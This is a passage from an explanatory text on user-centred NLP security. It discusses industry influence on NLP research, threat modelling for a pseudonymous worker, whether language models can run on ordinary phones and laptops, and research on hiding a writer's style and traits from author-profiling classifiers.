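### Industry authorship and funding

Companies can influence published research more directly by employing the people who do it. *The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023) searched the author affiliations of 78,187 papers in the ACL Anthology for the 100 largest technology companies on the New York Stock Exchange. The share of papers with at least one author from these companies rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022. The true share is probably higher, because the list left out private companies such as OpenAI and Hugging Face.

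Affiliations also don't show grants or internships, so the researchers picked one author at random from each paper at ACL 2022, a leading NLP conference, and looked up their CVs. Of the 681 authors in the final sample, 30% worked in industry. Among professors whose funding history was online, 66% had received money from companies. Among students with information online, 74% had held a company internship or scholarship. These percentages are rough because they come from a single conference and people who disclose such ties may differ from those who don't. They still suggest that counting only company employees leaves out most of the financial ties.

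Industry funded 38% of European professors and 72% of American ones. If company money largely determined topics, European professors might do more user-centred security research. Abdalla and colleagues did not test this, and European privacy law and public funding would complicate the comparison.

These figures are now out of date, and repeating the count in the same archive would miss more of the field than it used to, because NLP researchers increasingly publish elsewhere. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, followed 4,181 established NLP authors and found that general machine-learning conferences and journals accounted for about 4% of their papers in 2015 and 31% in 2025.

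### Dependence on company models and data

Researchers with no company funding may still need models and other resources that companies make. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, read a random sample of 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, another leading NLP conference. They recorded the datasets and pre-trained models each paper used and the earlier results it tried to beat. Eighty-seven of the papers used at least one pre-trained model, and nearly all such models came from industry. In every category, most of the cited works from 2022 had an industry author, compared with only 13.3% of that year's papers in the ACL Anthology.

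The comparison somewhat exaggerates dependence. A popular model counts again each time another paper uses it, so companies could dominate the citations by making a few very useful things. Aitken and colleagues also classified a paper as industry work if even one author belonged to a company. By that rule, 44 of the 100 sampled papers were industry work, but only 23 were when classified by the majority of authors. The main pattern was still present under the majority rule, but weaker.

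Security research also needs more access to a model than ordinary use provides. Someone testing a defence may want the model's internal weights or its scores for possible next words, and a company that offers the model as a service can withhold both. Data can be an even bigger obstacle. For example, a researcher studying how harassment develops in private messages needs messages that the platform holds.

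Even public data may depend on the company's choices. Meta runs a searchable library of the ads on its platforms. According to a December 2025 report in the Reuters series on the Pulitzer Prizes site, Meta staff noticed that Japanese regulators were using the library to check for scams. The staff identified the popular search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. According to internal documents, the aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone replied that this was not misleading, since Meta was removing the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. But a researcher who collected ads with those search terms would have underestimated how common scams were, because staff had removed fraudulent ads more thoroughly from those results than from the rest of the library.

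Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act addresses part of this problem by letting approved researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines to study "systemic risks" in the EU. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. This access could help an academic measure how a platform handles abuse, but it does not give the person receiving the abuse any data or a tool, and it does not cover smaller services.

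User-centred research also benefits from its dependence on companies. A university laboratory can rarely afford to train a large model, but it can adapt one that a company has released. Rescriber, the browser extension that removes personal details from prompts, works because small models can run on a user's own computer. Released models are particularly useful for this purpose because the company can't later restrict what users do with copies they already have.

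### Rewards for benchmark results

Academics have their own reasons to choose some problems over others. A benchmark is a shared set of test examples with an agreed way of scoring, and a system that beats all earlier scores is called "state of the art". In their sample of 100 papers, Aitken and colleagues counted 73 claims to the state of the art, 34 of them outright and 39 under some restriction, such as using very little training data. One paper made the claim even though its scores were on average 18.8% worse than the previous best. They classed three papers as work on ethics.

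Universities made 36 of the 73 claims and companies made 33, so this habit is not confined to industry. Aitken and colleagues quote an interview study in which NLP researchers described benchmark improvements as "the only results that are self-justifying to reviewers", meaning that any other kind of contribution needs more explanation.

This puts someone building a tool for individuals at a disadvantage. A toxicity classifier can be scored on a standard set of posts, but the value of a tool that disguises someone's writing depends on whether it fools software its user has never seen, whether the text still sounds right, and whether an ordinary person can install it. There may be no earlier score to beat. A doctoral student who needs publications could reasonably choose the classifier even with no company involved, so cutting industry funding would not solve this problem.

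The rewards may also be drawing researchers away from NLP conferences. Jurgens found that papers at general machine-learning conferences and journals received about 75% more citations than the most similar papers at NLP ones. When each paper was compared with one by the same author, the gap was 118%. Jurgens does not claim that the choice of venue causes the extra citations, but people who believe it does will act on that belief. The share of new researchers whose first three NLP papers appeared mainly at general machine-learning venues rose from 5% for those who started in 2019 to 21% for those who started in 2024.

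This could affect research on the harms Emmery had in mind, because in Mireshghallah and Li's count, profiling and similar dangers received less attention at machine-learning conferences than at NLP conferences. Such research could become rarer if authors who move to machine-learning conferences adapt to what reviewers there expect, but those conferences could become more varied if the authors keep their interests.

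### Has industry presence changed the topics?

The available studies show that industry presence grew, and that companies often publish on subjects close to their business. Abdalla and colleagues note that Salesforce, which sells software for dealing with customers, concentrated on dialogue systems, while Google's parent company Alphabet published heavily on machine translation. It is harder to tell whether companies' presence changes what everybody else studies.

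None of the studies discussed here has shown that companies' interests shape what gets studied. Aitken and colleagues say that their results do not prove corporate capture, which would require evidence that researchers would otherwise have asked different questions. They suggest comparing periods or subfields with more and less industry involvement. It would be even better to follow individual researchers before and after they gain or lose company funding.

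In Strauss and colleagues' count of generative-AI papers, universities paid only slightly more attention than companies did to harms that arise once products are in use. This suggests that employment by a company explains only part of the neglect, because the gap should be larger if it were the main cause. But many university researchers have industry funding and nearly all use industry models, so the university papers can't be treated as free of company influence. The incentive to improve benchmark scores could also have led both groups to neglect these harms.

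For now, it is reasonable to believe that company interests have some effect on research topics, because the mechanisms are plausible and the conditions they require exist. There is no good estimate of how large the effect is.

### Where companies' and users' interests meet

Providers can still have an incentive to protect users, and spam filtering is the standard example. Spam wastes the recipient's time, but it also uses the provider's storage and computing power and drives customers to competitors. In the formula, *B* is large, and *R* is small because an email provider usually earns nothing from spammers. In the example of the $3 million filter, a provider that bears only 2% of scam losses would still buy the filter if it kept enough customers to bring in another $2.8 million. Competition can therefore give providers some of the same incentive as a liability rule, provided that users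 notice the difference in protection and can easily leave.

Providers can also protect people in ways that no individual can. An email service that recognises a new spam campaign in a few mailboxes can block it in all the others. By contrast, a tool that people must install themselves protects only those who have heard of it, and the people in most danger may be the least able to set it up. Someone who wants to reduce total harm therefore has a good reason to work on defences for providers.

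Meta's record shows both the advantage and the risk of relying on a provider. In 2024 a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% in about half a year, which no outside researcher could have done. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide.

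*When User Needs Meet Power* (Parkin, 2025) is about the usability of security and privacy measures in general. Parkin argues that researchers too often assume any organisation will want an improvement once it has seen the evidence. In Parkin's view, they should instead assume that whoever has the power to adopt the improvement cares more about something else, such as cost, legal compliance or keeping customers. Parkin calls this approach "user second as user-centred". The aim is still to protect the user, but the plan starts with the needs of the organisation that would have to act.

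The researcher first works out what users need, then states which risk remains if nothing changes and which parts of the proposal are essential. Organisations tend to adopt the convenient parts and drop the rest, so it helps to decide in advance what can't be given up. For instance, if a system allows three password attempts and a researcher would like it to allow ten, the researcher might decide to accept five but no fewer.

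Next, the researcher identifies who could make the change and holds a "premortem", in which the planners imagine that this person has refused and ask why. Parkin suggests several responses. If the organisation is willing but short of money, the change can wait until it replaces the system anyway. If it listens only to its regulator, the researcher can approach the regulator. If it won't cooperate, the researcher can look for a way to protect users without it. Parkin's example is the spread of encrypted chat apps such as Signal after Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance.

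For the $3 million filter, each of these responses changes a different term of the condition. Adding the filter during a planned rebuild lowers *C*. Persuading a regulator to require refunds raises *s*. Showing that defrauded customers leave makes the provider aware of a larger *B*. Emmery might object that this lets companies decide which protections people get. Parkin's insistence on essential requirements is only a partial answer, because a company can still turn down a proposal that meets its needs less well than doing nothing.

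Users can then only work around the provider, and how well that works depends on the harm. Writers can hide from a profiler by rewording their posts before publishing them, which needs nobody's permission. People who see scam ads can install a tool that warns them about suspicious wording, but only the platform can check who paid for the ad.

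## Writing a threat model from the user's side

Software teams often build a threat model by asking what they are working on, what can go wrong, what they will do about it, and whether they did a good job. A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog points out that the first and third questions don't suit ordinary people. Most people are trying to live their lives, not "working on" technology, and they have no control over much of the technology that affects their security.

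Writing a threat model for a person takes five steps. The researcher chooses a harm that evidence shows people suffer, identifies the person at risk and the attacker, lists what each knows and can do, decides who will run the defence, and turns the result into measurable requirements.

Suppose a shift planner at a logistics company with 400 employees uses a pseudonym to post about unsafe working hours on an employer review site and a public forum. She wants colleagues and job applicants to read her posts but doesn't want the company to find out who wrote them.

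### Choosing the harm

Human-centred threat modelling starts from people rather than from a technique, such as fooling a classifier. A researcher who starts from a technique may end up solving a problem that nobody has. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", security researchers' label for a review), Usman and Zappala define human-centred threat modelling as a process for identifying how people perceive and respond to risks to themselves. They went through the titles and abstracts of 9,200 papers from six conferences on security, privacy and human-computer interaction, and analysed 78 that asked people about the threats they faced.

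Only 22 of the 78 papers explicitly described their work as threat modelling, and their threat models differed in content. All 22 included threats, 13 included attackers and five included defences. Only one included assets, which come first in most threat models for systems. Usman and Zappala propose a framework with four parts: the person's context, the threats, the strategies people already use to protect themselves, and their reflections on what works and what should change.

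They also separate threats from harms, which can be physical, emotional, relational or financial. For the planner, the threat is that the company identifies her. The harms are losing her job, working under a hostile manager and being shunned by colleagues. The distinction matters because she could suffer all of them even if no software identified her, for instance if a manager guessed it was her.

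In *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice*, Usman, Zou and Zappala (2025) interviewed 23 researchers who do this kind of work about how they learn about harms. Asking directly about privacy tends to produce little. One researcher asked participants what privacy meant to them and got almost no answer, although they had just spent half an hour describing how they protected it. It works better to ask about bad experiences, uncomfortable situations or things people dislike about a system. For groups already studied, the more useful question may be which known risks are most likely and most severe. It is hard to establish how often harms occur, and an interviewee at a large technology company said that even the company's data could not show this for many harms.

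Interviews also miss threats that people haven't noticed. One of the researchers had met people who used smart televisions without realising they were connected to the internet. Usman and Zappala chose to review only threats that people perceive, so their framework has the same gap. This gap is serious for language technology because someone who has never heard of author profiling can't name it as a worry. Interviews with people like the planner would probably reveal a fear of dismissal, but a specialist would have to add that the company could compare her posts with her work emails.

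Usman and colleagues likewise recommend combining participants' experience with researchers' expertise. Their evidence is limited because all 23 interviewees worked in North America or Europe and described their methods from memory.

### Attackers who know the person

The usual attacker in security research is an outsider who has no connection with the victim. People often face attackers who know them, live with them or have power over them. Warford, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, looked for patterns in who is most exposed. They reviewed 85 papers on 31 groups, including children, journalists, refugees and survivors of partner abuse. The final version, which Warford, Matthews and colleagues published in 2022, covers 95 papers. They use "at-risk user" for someone whose circumstances make a digital attack likelier or its consequences worse, and they found ten such circumstances:

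- Three come from society: legal or political conditions, oppression or stigma, and social norms that technology doesn't fit, such as sharing a phone with relatives.
- Three come from relationships: knowing the attacker, relying on somebody else for help, and having access to another person whom the attacker wants to reach.
- Four are personal: prominence, a lack of time or money, accessibility needs that technology doesn't meet, and access to something sensitive, such as medical records.

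Relationships and prominence tend to attract attackers who pursue one person, often with determination, while most of the other factors expose whole groups. This difference affects how strong a defence has to be. Someone who profiles thousands of accounts for advertising may not care if one of them is hard to classify, but an employer looking for a critic will keep trying.

Several factors apply to the planner. She has a relationship with the attacker, although Warford and colleagues illustrate that factor mainly with abusive partners and traffickers. She has access to internal rosters. If one of her posts spreads widely, she also becomes prominent, and the company has more reason to look for her. The framework works well as a checklist, but it can't show that a group is safe. Where Warford and colleagues recorded no link between a group and a factor, the papers they reviewed had not reported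 one, and most of that research concerned Western countries, especially the United States.

Each kind of attacker has an advantage that an outsider lacks. A partner may have the victim's phone, know the passcode and be able to demand access. An acquaintance may recognise an anecdote or a favourite phrase. A state can seize devices or force a platform or telephone company to bypass its own security. In 2019 the Sudanese government shut down the country's entire mobile data network to hinder activists. A service provider holds the text, account details and connection records.

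An employer combines several of these advantages. It has years of the planner's writing under her real name, and it may own the laptop she types on. It also knows her age, job and working hours, so it doesn't need to infer them. Unlike most strangers, it can seriously harm her on suspicion alone.

People may not think of attackers close to them unless somebody asks. Anell, Gröber and Krombholz interviewed 13 ordinary users and eight security experts for *End User and Expert Perceptions of Threats and Potential Countermeasures*, and concluded that the users, unlike the experts, overlooked friends and acquaintances. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because only one expert named intimate partners as people who might take someone's data, and two users but no experts mentioned stalking. An interviewer would do well to ask either group about partners, relatives, colleagues and employers one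 by one.

### What each side knows and can do

The company starts with 400 suspects. If the posts make clear that the writer works nights, only the 60 employees who do remain. If the posts also show inside knowledge of how planners draw up rosters, the list shrinks to the 12 planners on nights. If one post describes a meeting that only three of those planners attended, three suspects are left. The company can do all of this without language technology. It could then use software to compare the posts with emails from these three people.

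The facts in the posts therefore limit what a tool for disguising style can achieve. Even if the tool worked perfectly and the company could only guess among *k* equally likely suspects, the company would pick the right one with probability 1/*k*, which is one in three here. More rewording could not lower that probability, but leaving out the meeting would lower it to one in 12.

The planner knows her own posts and her colleagues' habits. She doesn't know whether the company is looking for her or what software it might use. She owns a phone, but her laptop belongs to the company.

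Emmery's criteria for user-centred tools assume a defender with similarly little knowledge and equipment. There are seven of them:

- The tool needs no knowledge of the target model, the one that the user wants to mislead, because the user can't know which model somebody will run on their posts.
- It works out of the box, because the designer can't assume that users have the skill to adjust it.
- It runs in a reasonable time, because users don't have the equipment for long computations.
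- It processes text on the user's own machine, so that protecting the text doesn't mean handing it to yet another central service.
- It works across several platforms. People use more than one, and a bullying filter made for a single platform would miss much of what they receive.
- It uses only data that the user can see, such as their own conversations or a profile. A platform can also analyse the whole network of who is in contact with whom.
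- The public can obtain it, with documentation and examples, because a tool that stays in the laboratory can't protect anyone outside it.

Emmery's experiments show how hard it is to satisfy all seven. Bullying classifiers performed much better when they judged whole profiles instead of single messages, but this required access to many users' data and would have meant running the system centrally. To hide their writing style, users could train a substitute for the unknown target model on data they had collected. This requires no access to the target, but most people couldn't do it, so a developer would have to train the substitute in advance for the tool to work without setup.

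The criteria also barely cover the people around the user. A tool could meet all seven and still expose the planner if she installed it on the company's laptop. Other people might also notice that she uses it. *Experiencing Apple's Lockdown Mode* (Mader, Eichenmüller and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration that websites can detect when a visitor has turned on Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting that blocks risky features to protect people from sophisticated spyware. Similarly, if only one of the 12 planners wrote posts with the oddly flat wording of an automatic rewriter, the company would want to know who had such a tool. The threat model should therefore include who else can access the user's device and whether anyone can tell that the user has a defence.

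### What a phone or laptop can run

Emmery's own tools did not fully meet the criterion for running time. They relied on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, which Emmery called "quite slow" to run text through. The experiments on bullying classifiers took several days on an expensive machine with a graphics processor. Emmery concluded that the word-replacement models in those experiments were not realistic for individual users, and hoped that smaller models would help.

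However, those experiments processed entire datasets, while the planner needs to process only one post at a time. Emmery's method for hiding an author's traits tests each possible replacement word separately. If ten words in a post each have 20 possible replacements, a computer that takes a tenth of a second per test would finish all 200 tests in 20 seconds. Memory is not an obstacle either, because the common version of BERT has about 110 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which take up less than half a gigabyte.

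A current language model can rewrite whole sentences, but it is much larger. Its parameters take up roughly

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Developers often compress models to 4 bits per parameter, usually with a modest loss of quality. A model with 3 billion parameters then needs 1.5 GB of memory, one with 8 billion needs 4 GB, one with 14 billion needs 7 GB and one with 70 billion needs 35 GB. The operating system, other apps and the text being processed also need memory, so a phone with 8 GB can run a model of about 3 or 4 billion parameters. A laptop with 16 GB can comfortably run one of 8 billion, or one of 14 billion if little else is open. A model of 70 billion parameters is too large for either device.

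Speed depends mainly on how fast the device can move data. In a standard model, the processor has to read every parameter from memory to produce each token, so tokens per second can't exceed the memory's transfer rate divided by the model's size. A phone that transfers 60 GB per second could produce at most 40 tokens a second with the 1.5 GB model, and a laptop that transfers 100 GB per second could produce at most 25 with the 4 GB model. A post of 200 words is about 270 tokens, so rewriting it would take at least 7 seconds on the phone and 11 on the laptop. Real speeds are lower, particularly on a hot phone, but somebody who posts once a week would tolerate even three times the wait.

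In late 2026, speed is no longer a good reason to send a user's short texts to a server, but quality may still be. A 3-billion-parameter model is more likely than a large one to distort the meaning of a complaint or miss a revealing detail. The planner's employer can rent the strongest models available, while she can only use models that fit on her phone.

Some people also have devices older than an "ordinary" one. Warford and colleagues found that people on low incomes may depend on phones too old to receive security updates. A phone with 4 GB of memory might be able to run a model with 1 billion parameters, or only a word-replacement tool. Mader and colleagues thought Lockdown Mode met only one principle for at-risk users well, that of supporting old devices, since it is available on iPhones up to nine years old. A designer who tests only on this year's phones may exclude many of the people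 who need the tool.

### Choosing who runs the defence

The defence can run on the user's device, at an organisation the user trusts, or at the service provider. Each choice has different consequences.

| | User's device | Trusted third party | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Text can stay on the device, but anyone with access to the device may find the tool | Staff see the text and could leak it or have to hand it over | The provider already has the text and account data, and may itself be the attacker |
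| Coverage | Any platform, but only people who install the tool | Several platforms, but only as many people as the staff can help | Everyone on one platform |
| Cost | The user's time and hardware, plus maintenance by a developer | Staff and training | Engineering and computing, but little per user |
| Accountability | The user is in control, but may have nobody to turn to if the tool fails | The organisation answers to its clients, members or funders | Courts and regulators can intervene, but users can rarely check what the provider does |

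Local software gives the user the most privacy, but it leaves the person at risk to protect themselves. It is also hard to maintain. Researchers told Usman and colleagues that they struggled to keep their tools working as operating systems changed and to support users' different set-ups. Graduate students often lead such projects and leave after publication, so nobody may be left to fix the software. One exception is IoT Inspector, an open-source tool from New York University that lets people check what their smart home devices are doing.

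Trusted organisations can help people who couldn't manage a tool alone. Cornell Tech's Clinic to End Tech Abuse, for example, works directly with survivors of partner violence. Mader and colleagues describe how the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists kept the Panama Papers investigation secret among nearly 400 journalists, many of whom had little experience with secure technology. The consortium gave them convenient tools with strong default settings and provided staff to help.

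But relying on a third party is one of the ten risk factors, because the helper learns private information and an attacker may impersonate the helper. Organisations also have their own priorities. The 12 library IT staff interviewed for *Real-World Security for At-Risk Users* (Warford, 2023) put visitors' privacy first. Erasing a public computer after every session protects the previous visitor, but makes longer tasks, such as writing a CV, harder for people without a computer at home.

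Providers can reach far more people, but their defences may not fit any particular person's situation. Lockdown Mode runs on the user's phone, but Apple decides what it does. In a study by Mader and colleagues, the lead author kept a diary of using it for three months. Apple gave little precise information about who needed it or which threats it addressed. Users could make exceptions for some websites, but had to accept most of the other restrictions as a package. Lockdown Mode produced many warnings about harmless events, such as a friend sharing contact details, and did nothing to stop users from giving away sensitive information themselves. None of the researchers was at risk, so the diary can't show how the setting feels to someone under attack. The diary is still good evidence that a defence can run on the user's device without being user-centred.

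A mixture of protections is probably best for the planner. A tool on her own phone can reword drafts without showing them to anyone. An adviser at a trade union could notice that mentioning the meeting in a draft could identify her, but would then know who she is. The review site and the forum can help mainly by collecting little about her, because a court can't make them disclose records they don't have. Neither the union nor the sites can replace the tool, since the company can analyse her published posts without asking either.

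### Turning the threat model into requirements

The requirement "protects the user's identity" is too vague to test. A measurable requirement specifies the attacker, the conditions and the result that counts as success. For the planner, the attacker is a company with signed emails from all 12 night-shift planners. It can also combine all her posts, so testing one post at a time would make the tool look safer than it is.

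If a tool hid her style perfectly, the company could only guess which of the 12 writers she was, so the pass mark is one in 12, or about 8%. Measuring that rate takes many test writers, each hidden among 11 others. The other pass marks below depend less on calculation, and a designer should settle them with people in the planner's position. Someone who could lose her job may gladly wait a minute for a safer text but reject a tool that tones down her complaint.

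| What the planner needs | How to tell whether the tool provides it |
|---|---|
| The company can't recognise her style | Given all of a writer's posts and signed emails from 12 candidates, software that the developer did not train against picks the right person no more than about 8% of the time |
| She notices facts that give her away | The tool flags at least nine in ten details that colleagues say would help them identify the writer |
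| Her complaint stays intact | Readers find the same complaint in at least 19 of 20 reworded posts |
| The tool doesn't draw attention | Readers and detection software do no better than chance at telling reworded posts from ordinary ones |
| She can use it without help | Most first-time users without technical training finish a post within ten minutes |
| It is fast enough | A 200-word post takes less than a minute on a phone with 8 GB of memory |
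| Her drafts stay private | The tool works with the phone's network connections off and keeps no drafts unless she asks it to |
| It works wherever she posts | It passes the same tests on the review site and the forum |
| It needs only data she has | It runs on her own writing and public text, without platform records or colleagues' emails |
| She can get it and judge it | It is free to download, with source code, instructions, a named maintainer and a plain statement of what it can't protect against |

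## Building a tool that hides a writer's style and traits

The shift planner's tool has to mislead profiling software that its developer has never seen. Building a profiler is a good way to learn what such software can do.

### Training a profiler in a day

A profiler learns which features of a text go with which trait. These features can include punctuation, sentence length, the frequency of words like "the" and "of", and content words. Emmery quotes examples from gender prediction, where "beard", "boxers" and "girlfriend" point to a male author and "hubby", "pedicure" and "earrings" to a female one. These associations are stereotypes, but they hold often enough to help a profiler. Researchers have predicted age, income, education, religion and mental health problems in the same way.

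Labelled examples used to be the main expense. In *Simple Queries as Distant Labels for Predicting Gender on Twitter*, Emmery, Chrupała and Daelemans (2017) got them by searching for tweets with phrases such as "I'm a man" or "I'm a girl". One week of results led to 19,307 profiles. Many of the tweets were not self-reports, so the researchers threw out retweets and quotations. They also reversed the label when the wording implied the opposite, as in "Don't just assume I'm a guy". In a sample labelled by hand, these rules raised the share of correct labels from 81% to 90%. They were left with 6,610 profiles and 16.8 million tweets.

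They then deleted the tweets that had revealed the answer, divided each person's remaining tweets into batches of 200, and trained a simple off-the-shelf classifier on words, word pairs and three-character sequences. Downloading the tweets took about 21 hours, preparing them took three, and training took a few minutes.

This profiler's accuracy averaged 75.0% over three test sets, compared with 76.4% for a profiler trained on profiles that crowd workers had labelled and 63.0% for always guessing "female". An accuracy of 75% is too low to be sure about any one person, but it is good enough for someone who wants to sort thousands of strangers.

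### Imitating another group or removing the signal

The idea of using software to hide a writer's style dates from about 2000, around the time of the watermarking research. Researchers then hoped machine translation could do it but thought it was not yet good enough. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt gave the field its modern form in 2012 by treating hiding as an attack on a classifier, in which the writer either imitates somebody else or obscures their own style. One method they tried was translating a text into another language and back.

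Early automatic tools often ruined the text. In examples from *The Case for Being Average* (2017), machine translation turned "I am proud" into "I believe expensive", and the paper's own method turned "he shall never, never know it" into "he shall ever know it".

A tool designed to fool a profiler as often as possible usually ends up imitating another group, because swapping a few telling words is the quickest way to do so. One such tool changed "school" to "wedding", which made an age classifier take a teenager for an adult but also changed the event the sentence described. Emmery adds that a writer may not want the opposite label. An adult may not want to sound like a teenager, or a conservative like a socialist.

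A profiler that is always wrong also reveals information about the trait. Suppose a trait has two equally common values and a profiler judges rewritten texts with accuracy *a*. An attacker who knows about the tool can reverse every answer to get an accuracy of 1 − *a*, and so can always achieve the larger of *a* and 1 − *a*. An accuracy of 10% is therefore as useful to the attacker as 90%, and only 50% is useless. If the trait has five equally common values, a profiler that is always wrong still rules out one value for each text, which improves a random guess from 20% to 25%. The best goal for the tool is to keep the profiler's accuracy near chance, which Emmery calls obfuscation by invariance.

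Average accuracy can be misleading, though. It would also fall to 50% if the tool did nothing for half of its users and made the profiler wrong about all the others, so a developer needs to look at results for each writer.

### Removing style with gradient reversal

Emmery, Manjavacas Arevalo and Chrupała (2018), in *Style Obfuscation by Invariance*, tried to remove the signal with a neural network that rewrites whole sentences. It works as follows:

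1. An encoder reads a sentence and turns it into a list of numbers.
2. A decoder tries to write the sentence again from those numbers.
3. A small classifier tries to tell from the same numbers which style the sentence was in.
4. Training changes the decoder and the classifier so that each makes fewer errors.
5. Training changes the encoder so that the decoder makes fewer errors but the classifier makes more.

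The last step depends on a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the classifier. A gradient shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Let *R* be the error in rebuilding the sentence, *S* the classifier's error and θ the encoder's parameters. Each training step changes them by

θ ← θ − η(∂*R*/∂θ − λ ∂*S*/∂θ),

where η is the size of the step and λ sets how strongly the encoder works against the classifier. In ordinary training both gradients would have the same sign, and the encoder would learn to make style easier to recognise. The layer reverses the sign of the classifier's gradient, so the encoder learns to leave style out.

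However, the decoder needs some information about style to rebuild the exact words, so the two goals conflict. To reduce the conflict, the researchers gave the decoder the original style label separately. The encoder then needed to store less information about style.

The researchers tested the network on five English translations of the Bible, which express the same content verse by verse in different styles. One is in simplified English, for example, and another follows the sentence structure of the Greek and Hebrew. The adversary was a separate classifier that identified which translation an unseen verse came from 86.6% of the time, while guessing would be right 20% of the time. For comparison, they trained a system on matching verses to imitate a chosen translation, although a real user would not have such texts.

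Four people with a background in linguistics rated 20 verses from each of three systems for meaning and grammar, from 1 (worst) to 3 (best). BLEU measures how many short word sequences the output shares with the original, and identical texts score 100.

| System | Adversary's accuracy | BLEU | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder only | 84.4% | 79.5 | – | – |
| With gradient reversal | 70.8% | 60.0 | – | – |
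| With gradient reversal and style label | 38.3% | 51.9 | 2.12 | 2.32 |
| The same with random noise added | 24.6% | 30.0 | 1.35 | 1.66 |
| Imitation of another translation | 8.0% | 34.9 | 1.88 | 2.21 |

Emmery and colleagues concluded that the adversary's accuracy could fall to chance and that the output was as good as an imitation system's, but no single system did both. On the text that raters liked best, the adversary's accuracy was still almost twice the chance level. The noisier version brought accuracy close to chance, but its score for meaning was not far above the minimum. This version turned a verse about a deserted city into one beginning "A man dwelleth without an dry land".

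The Bible is also a poor stand-in for ordinary writing. Its translations differ in age and method rather than in their authors' gender or politics, and Emmery admits that neutral style is hard to recognise in such archaic text. *Style or Content?* (2026), which also uses Bible translations, points out that many English versions are revisions of earlier ones. Two versions in Emmery's experiment, the American Standard Version and the World English Bible, share 68% of their combined vocabulary. The adversary was also trained only on original verses. Emmery expects an attacker who trained a classifier specifically to recover the style would probably succeed.

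### Replacing the words that give a trait away

In *Adversarial Stylometry in the Wild*, Emmery, Kádár and Chrupała (2021) switched to changing individual words. Because the writer cannot see the target model, they test the changes on a substitute model. Transferability is the extent to which changes that mislead the substitute also mislead the target.

1. Train a substitute profiler on available data. Theirs was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word and word pair and converts the total into a probability.
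2. Rank the words. For each word, delete it and measure how far the score for the writer's true trait falls.
3. Propose replacements for the highest-ranked words. One method looks up words with similar meanings. Another hides the word and has the language model BERT fill the gap from the context. A third hides only part of BERT's internal representation of the word, so that some of the original meaning remains.
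4. Try the replacements, keep the one that lowers the substitute's confidence most, and go on to the next word. Stop when the substitute changes its prediction.
5. Give the finished text to a target model that played no part in choosing the changes.

The sentence "My hubby booked me a pedicure" can serve as an example, with invented weights. "Hubby" adds 1.6 to the score for "woman", "pedicure" adds 1.2 and the other words together add 0.3. The total *z* is 3.1, so the probability of "woman" is 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*), or 96%. The tool ranks "hubby" first because deleting it lowers the score most. The possible replacements are "partner", with a weight of 0.1, and "wife", with −1.4. For "pedicure", the tool proposes "appointment", with a weight of 0.

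| Sentence | Score | Probability of "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| My hubby booked me a pedicure | 3.1 | 96% |
| My partner booked me a pedicure | 1.6 | 83% |
| My partner booked me an appointment | 0.4 | 60% |
| My wife booked me a pedicure | 0.1 | 52% |
| My wife booked me an appointment | −1.1 | 25% |

The automatic rule would choose "wife", because it lowers the score most, and then "appointment". The sentence would be false, and the profiler would predict with fairly high confidence that the writer was a man. "Partner" and "appointment" keep the sentence true, though vaguer, and bring the prediction close to chance. Emmery and colleagues therefore suggested letting the writer choose among the replacements. A target profiler would have different weights. If it gave the original sentence a score of 2.6 and the version with "partner" and "appointment" a score of 1.0, its estimated probability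 that the writer was a woman would fall only from 93% to 73%.

### How well the changes transferred

The researchers targeted two gender profilers trained on the profiles that crowd workers had labelled. One had the same design as the substitute, while the other also examined six-character sequences and learned in a different way. They attacked 200 batches of up to 100 tweets each, on which chance accuracy was 55%. The table shows the targets' accuracy after BERT had filled in hidden words.

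| Training data for the substitute | Target of the same design | Target of a different design |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.5% | 94.0% |
| Tweets from hate-speech research | 41.5% | 79.0% |
| Self-reports collected in a day | 12.0% | 42.0% |
| The target's own training data | 0.0% | 8.5% |

The self-reports from 2017 transferred best of the data a user could realistically get, probably because the substitute trained on them had learned much the same associations as the target. It was correct on 89% of the target's test data, compared with 62% for the substitute trained on hate-speech research. This is encouraging for user-centred research because the self-reports cost almost nothing to collect.

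The 12% accuracy in the column for targets of the same design is also a problem. It is so far below chance that an attacker who reversed the answers would be right 88% of the time. The same method brought the other target down to 42%, where reversing the answers would give only 58%, so a writer who doesn't know the target can't tell when to stop changing the text.

The experiment covered one trait with two values, on one platform. The method is slow on large datasets. It also changes mostly content words, so it might work less well against a profiler that relies on sentence structure.

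### Hiding the trait, keeping the meaning and looking normal

TextFooler, the word-replacement method, originally accepted a replacement only if the new word was the same part of speech as the old one and the whole text stayed similar enough. These checks removed most of the protection. With them on and the substitute model trained on self-reports, a target model of a different design was still right 89% of the time.

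Removing a writer's style and traits made the text less reliable. BERT turned "i need another job asap" into "i need another guy man". All three people who judged this tweet thought it was unaltered, even though it no longer mentions a job. In the same test, judges spotted 95% of the texts altered with looked-up synonyms but only 62% of those where BERT had filled in hidden words. The test was small, with three judges for each set of training data, and they assessed only whether a text looked altered, not whether it kept its meaning.

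Automatic similarity scores don't solve this problem. The altered tweet keeps three of the original's five words, so a simple overlap score would be 60%. "Looking for new work urgently" would score zero, even though it is a good paraphrase. More advanced scores use a language model to compare meanings, but they will tend to be higher for a tool that chose its words with the same kind of model. An unchanged text also gets the maximum score on all these measures, so tools that change little score well. Emmery recommends putting more effort into human evaluation, perhaps by having people edit texts interactively to show what a good result looks like.

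The rewriting itself may also be detectable. In *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) found that researchers had rarely checked for this, but the few who tried to recognise particular obfuscation methods had succeeded. They concluded that no automatic method then available reliably hid the author while keeping the meaning.

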